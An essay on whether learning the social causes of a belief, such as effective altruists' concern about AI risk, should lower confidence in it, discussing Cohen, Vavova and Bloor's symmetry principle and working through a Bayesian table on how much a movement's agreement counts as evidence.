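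Some philosophers think the origin of a belief is never a reason to doubt it. Ronald Dworkin held that a person with good reasons for a belief can count herself lucky that her upbringing inclined her towards it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls the consequences of this view absurd. If you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital. Learning that your thinking may have gone wrong is a reason to trust its results less.

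### Oxford, Harvard and the lucky student

The best-known example of this problem comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000), in *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he could do his graduate work at either Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford relied on a distinction between analytic truths, which are true solely because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on more than that. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, denied that anyone could sort truths in this way. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were not good.

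Most people of Cohen's generation who studied at Harvard had rejected the distinction, and he could not believe that this was a coincidence. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, because going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Cohen worried about people who inherit a belief and can't honestly say that their grounds for it are better than their opponents'. He imagined twins separated at birth, one now a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic, who realise that each would have the other's faith if they had swapped homes. He did not think this worry applied to every inherited belief. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round would think it flat if her parents had taught her so, but she can point to overwhelming grounds for her view.

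One answer is that people inside a community know the case for its views in more depth than outsiders do. Cohen rejected this answer because an Oxford student can be pretty sure that Harvard students know an equally deep case for the other side. The answer works better for AI risk. When Karnofsky's team looked for sceptics before 2016, most of the researchers they met had spent little time on the question, so they did not have an equally deep case against it. But the answer supports only the belief that AI is dangerous. To rank AI above factory farming, an effective altruist also has to judge the case for helping farmed animals, and people at animal charities know that case better than she does.

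According to Vavova, White argues that cases like Cohen's are about disagreement. Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion, and how he came to study at Oxford gives him no further reason for doubt. Vavova replies that a belief can be suspect even when nobody disputes it, for example when a dictator has brainwashed everyone. This matters for a movement that people leave when they dislike its priorities. If all the doubters have left, the remaining members will see no disagreement, but they still have a reason to worry about their beliefs.

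Vavova proposes testing a belief by setting aside both it and the evidence that convinced you, then asking whether you have any other reason to think you made a mistake. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for ill elderly people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden cues in the video that made them find the data compelling. You can't argue that you must have been in the other half because pet therapy works, since you have set that belief aside. The 50% chance that the cues influenced you is a reason to think you made a mistake, so you should be less confident.

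Vavova's principle requires people to lower their confidence only when they have a good independent reason to suspect an error. They don't have to prove their own reliability before they believe anything, which would lead to doubting everything. By this standard, Cohen probably should have worried, because he considered the two universities equally good, yet at least one of them was leading its students to a mistaken view. He could have stopped worrying if he had known that Quine was charismatic and his Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, was dull, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely than Oxford's to adopt a view because of a teacher's charm.

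The computer science student who came to fear AI in 2017 could apply the same test. She can't assume that AI is dangerous in order to argue that she was lucky to join a group that worried about it. She can notice that she admired the older students who worried about AI, and that a grant was available if she agreed with them. She can also point out that people in the same circle predicted the AI progress of 2025 very accurately. That is independent evidence of their judgement about what AI would be able to do, but not about whether anyone could control it. She might also reflect that an equally thoughtful group across town would have given her different priorities, which would give her, like Cohen, a reason to be less sure of her ranking of causes.

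The student can lose some confidence without changing her mind. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning about such an influence is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. He thinks the discovery can still give the believer a practical reason to investigate. The student could spend a month reading the best critics of AI risk, or ask her flatmate and others who stopped coming why they left.

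### Bloor's symmetry principle

Many people assume that only mistaken beliefs need a sociological explanation. Freedman (2005) reports in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* that the philosopher Larry Laudan made this a rule, holding that sociologists may explain a belief only if its rational merits can't explain it. By that rule, a critic who attributes effective altruists' concern about AI to their jobs and friends must first show that their arguments are inadequate, or she has assumed what she needs to prove.

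David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, took the opposite view in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. His symmetry principle, which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes, is that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". A historian who follows it would look at training, reputation and money to explain both why some doctors accepted the germ theory of disease and why others rejected it.

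In Briatte (2007), *Interview with David Bloor*, Bloor said that symmetry means being equally curious about true and false beliefs, which presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. He rejected his critics' frequent readings that all beliefs are equally valid or that evidence has no effect on scientists. If Bloor is right, finding social causes for concern about AI does not by itself show whether the concern is justified, since correct beliefs have social causes too.

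Laudan and Bloor disagree about what sociologists should explain, but on both views, a social explanation for concern about AI risk doesn't by itself show that AI is safe.

Freedman accepts Bloor's claim that standards of good reasoning come from social life, but she denies that all causes of belief are the same type. She asks how a commitment to a standard of reasoning could be the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. A person who drops a belief because it contradicts her other beliefs is following a norm that her society taught her, and an explanation of why she dropped it must include that norm.

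Her objection helps clarify the dispute about effective altruism. Karnofsky's habit of seeking counterarguments and his friendships with AI researchers were both social influences in a broad sense. But seeking counterarguments tends to expose mistakes, while friendship can easily keep them from being corrected. A sociological explanation does the most to discredit the concern about AI if it shows that the concern would have spread just as well had it been wrong.

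### What a movement's agreement is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a sociological explanation can weaken the evidence provided by a movement's agreement. Suppose someone judges from the arguments alone that there is a 5% chance the risk from AI is real, then learns that a movement of intelligent people has concluded that it is. Suppose also that the movement had a 90% chance of reaching this conclusion if the risk were real. How far she should change her mind depends on how likely the movement was to reach the same conclusion if the risk were not real.

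Imagine 1,000 such movements, each worried about a different danger. The danger is real in 50 cases, and 45 of those movements conclude that it is. Some of the other 950 movements wrongly reach the same conclusion.

| Probability of agreement if the risk is not real | Movements that agree and are right | Movements that agree and are wrong | Chance that the risk is real, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
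| 0.1 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 45 | 760 | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 855 | 5% |

If effective altruists examine dangers independently and seldom raise false alarms, their agreement should raise an observer's estimate from 5% to about 32%. If their founders, friends and funders would probably have led them to the same view whether or not it was true, the estimate should rise only to about 5.6%. A successful sociological explanation therefore removes nearly all of the agreement's value as evidence.

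The sociological explanation does not lower her estimate below the 5% she started with. It would do that only if the movement were more likely to fear AI if AI were safe than if it were dangerous, which is a much stranger claim. Her 5% came from the arguments, so she would have to find a fault in them to lower it. Since even a 5% chance means an expected loss of 400 million lives, she could fully accept the sociological explanation and still think AI is a very important problem.

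The starting probability matters more than the movement's agreement. In the interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Someone who applies it to AI might start with a probability of one in 10,000, or 0.01%. Even the agreement of the more independent movement would then raise her estimate to only about 0.09%.

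The same arithmetic shows whose opinions are most informative. If a movement is predisposed to fear AI, with a probability of 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, a lack of fear would be more surprising than fear and would lower a 5% estimate of the danger to about 2.6%. Members who have the same background and friends but remain unconvinced therefore deserve more attention than one more member who is convinced. For the same reason, concern from people outside the movement counts for more if they reached it independently.

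### The same test for other beliefs

Bloor thought sociologists should apply their explanations to sociology itself. People who cite social causes to discredit the concern about AI risk should likewise apply that test to the beliefs they prefer.

Effective altruism's early focus on global poverty also had social causes. Singer's influence, GiveWell's preference for measurable results and the ease of explaining poverty to newcomers would probably have led early members to prioritize poverty even if it was not the best choice. Their agreement was therefore no better as evidence than later agreement about AI.

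Trials show that malaria nets save lives, and that finding holds whatever a person's social circle. But no trial shows that buying nets does more good than improving the lives of hens or preventing a pandemic. So a critic who ranks AI risk lower because social factors led people to prioritize it can't treat malaria as the unbiased alternative.

Critics in rival fields have interests as well. In its position paper, AlgorithmWatch argues that seemingly neutral reasoning directs attention to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers" and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. People who have spent their careers on those immediate harms compete with AI safety researchers for money and attention, so they have reason to say this whether or not the catastrophes are imaginary. Their agreement that talk of extinction is a distraction is therefore also weak evidence. But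 Gebru's interests don't affect the strength of her argument that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything.

The test also applies to people who dismiss AI risk. In 2015, AI researchers had professional reasons to ignore the subject. If there was a 90% chance they would ignore the danger if it was not real and an 80% chance if it was, their silence should lower a 5% estimate that the danger is real only to about 4.5%. Karnofsky had given such silence much more weight in 2012. Investors such as Andreessen, who expect to profit from faster AI development, would also be likely to call the danger exaggerated whether or not it is real.

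Some people are still more reliable than others when the test is applied evenly. Some have more to gain from their opinions, and some lose money or reputation by holding theirs.

### When judgement does most of the work

A critic could object that it is no use telling people to ignore the consensus and judge the arguments directly. That works for a mathematical proof, because anyone with the training can check each step. But someone assessing the case for AI risk in 2015 had to estimate what goals an unbuilt machine might have and whether people would notice a problem in time. She had almost no data, so she had to rely mostly on her judgement, which her friends and temperament were likely to influence.

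In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) makes a similar point about speculation on AI in general. AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, and he attributes this partly to vague theoretical assumptions and partly to the worldviews of people working in a field full of unknowns. On this view, social influences supplied many of the argument's premises, so removing them would not leave a neutral argument to assess.

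The objection is strongest against precise forecasts. Karnofsky based his 20-year forecast largely on private conversations with friends, so readers cannot check the number, even if they examine his reasoning carefully.

Social causes can also mislead a reader with perfect judgement, by affecting which arguments she sees. Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI is dangerous and ten equally good ones that it is not. Donors pay people to work on the danger, and those people write up nine of the ten. People who find the idea silly mostly work on other things, and publish only two of the opposing arguments. A reader who weighs all eleven fairly will conclude that AI is dangerous. This problem was more serious in 2015 than it is today, because AI companies and their investors can now afford to publicise the other side.

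These are good reasons to be less certain, but not to settle on a low estimate of the risk. As Vavova notes, people generally can't correct for a bias unless they know how it has affected them. A member's friends probably pushed her estimate up, but her hopes for technology or her embarrassment at predicting disaster may have pushed it down. Someone who was confident in 2015 that AI would be safe was relying on judgement just as heavily.

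Uncertainty about the estimate may not reduce the priority of AI much either. Someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, should act as though it were about 5%. Many people distrust this method because it allows a speculative danger to outrank a well-understood one, and they can reasonably prefer to spend their money where the evidence is better. Knowing the social origins of each side's view won't resolve this disagreement about how to act on poor evidence.

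The objection is also weaker where a belief rests on experiments rather than judgement, because people who dislike effective altruism can repeat the experiments. But nobody can test whether losing control of AI systems would lead to human extinction, or whether another dollar does more good in AI safety than in malaria prevention. A member who suspects she took her views from her friends should therefore doubt her ranking of causes much more than she doubts that AI systems are hard to control.
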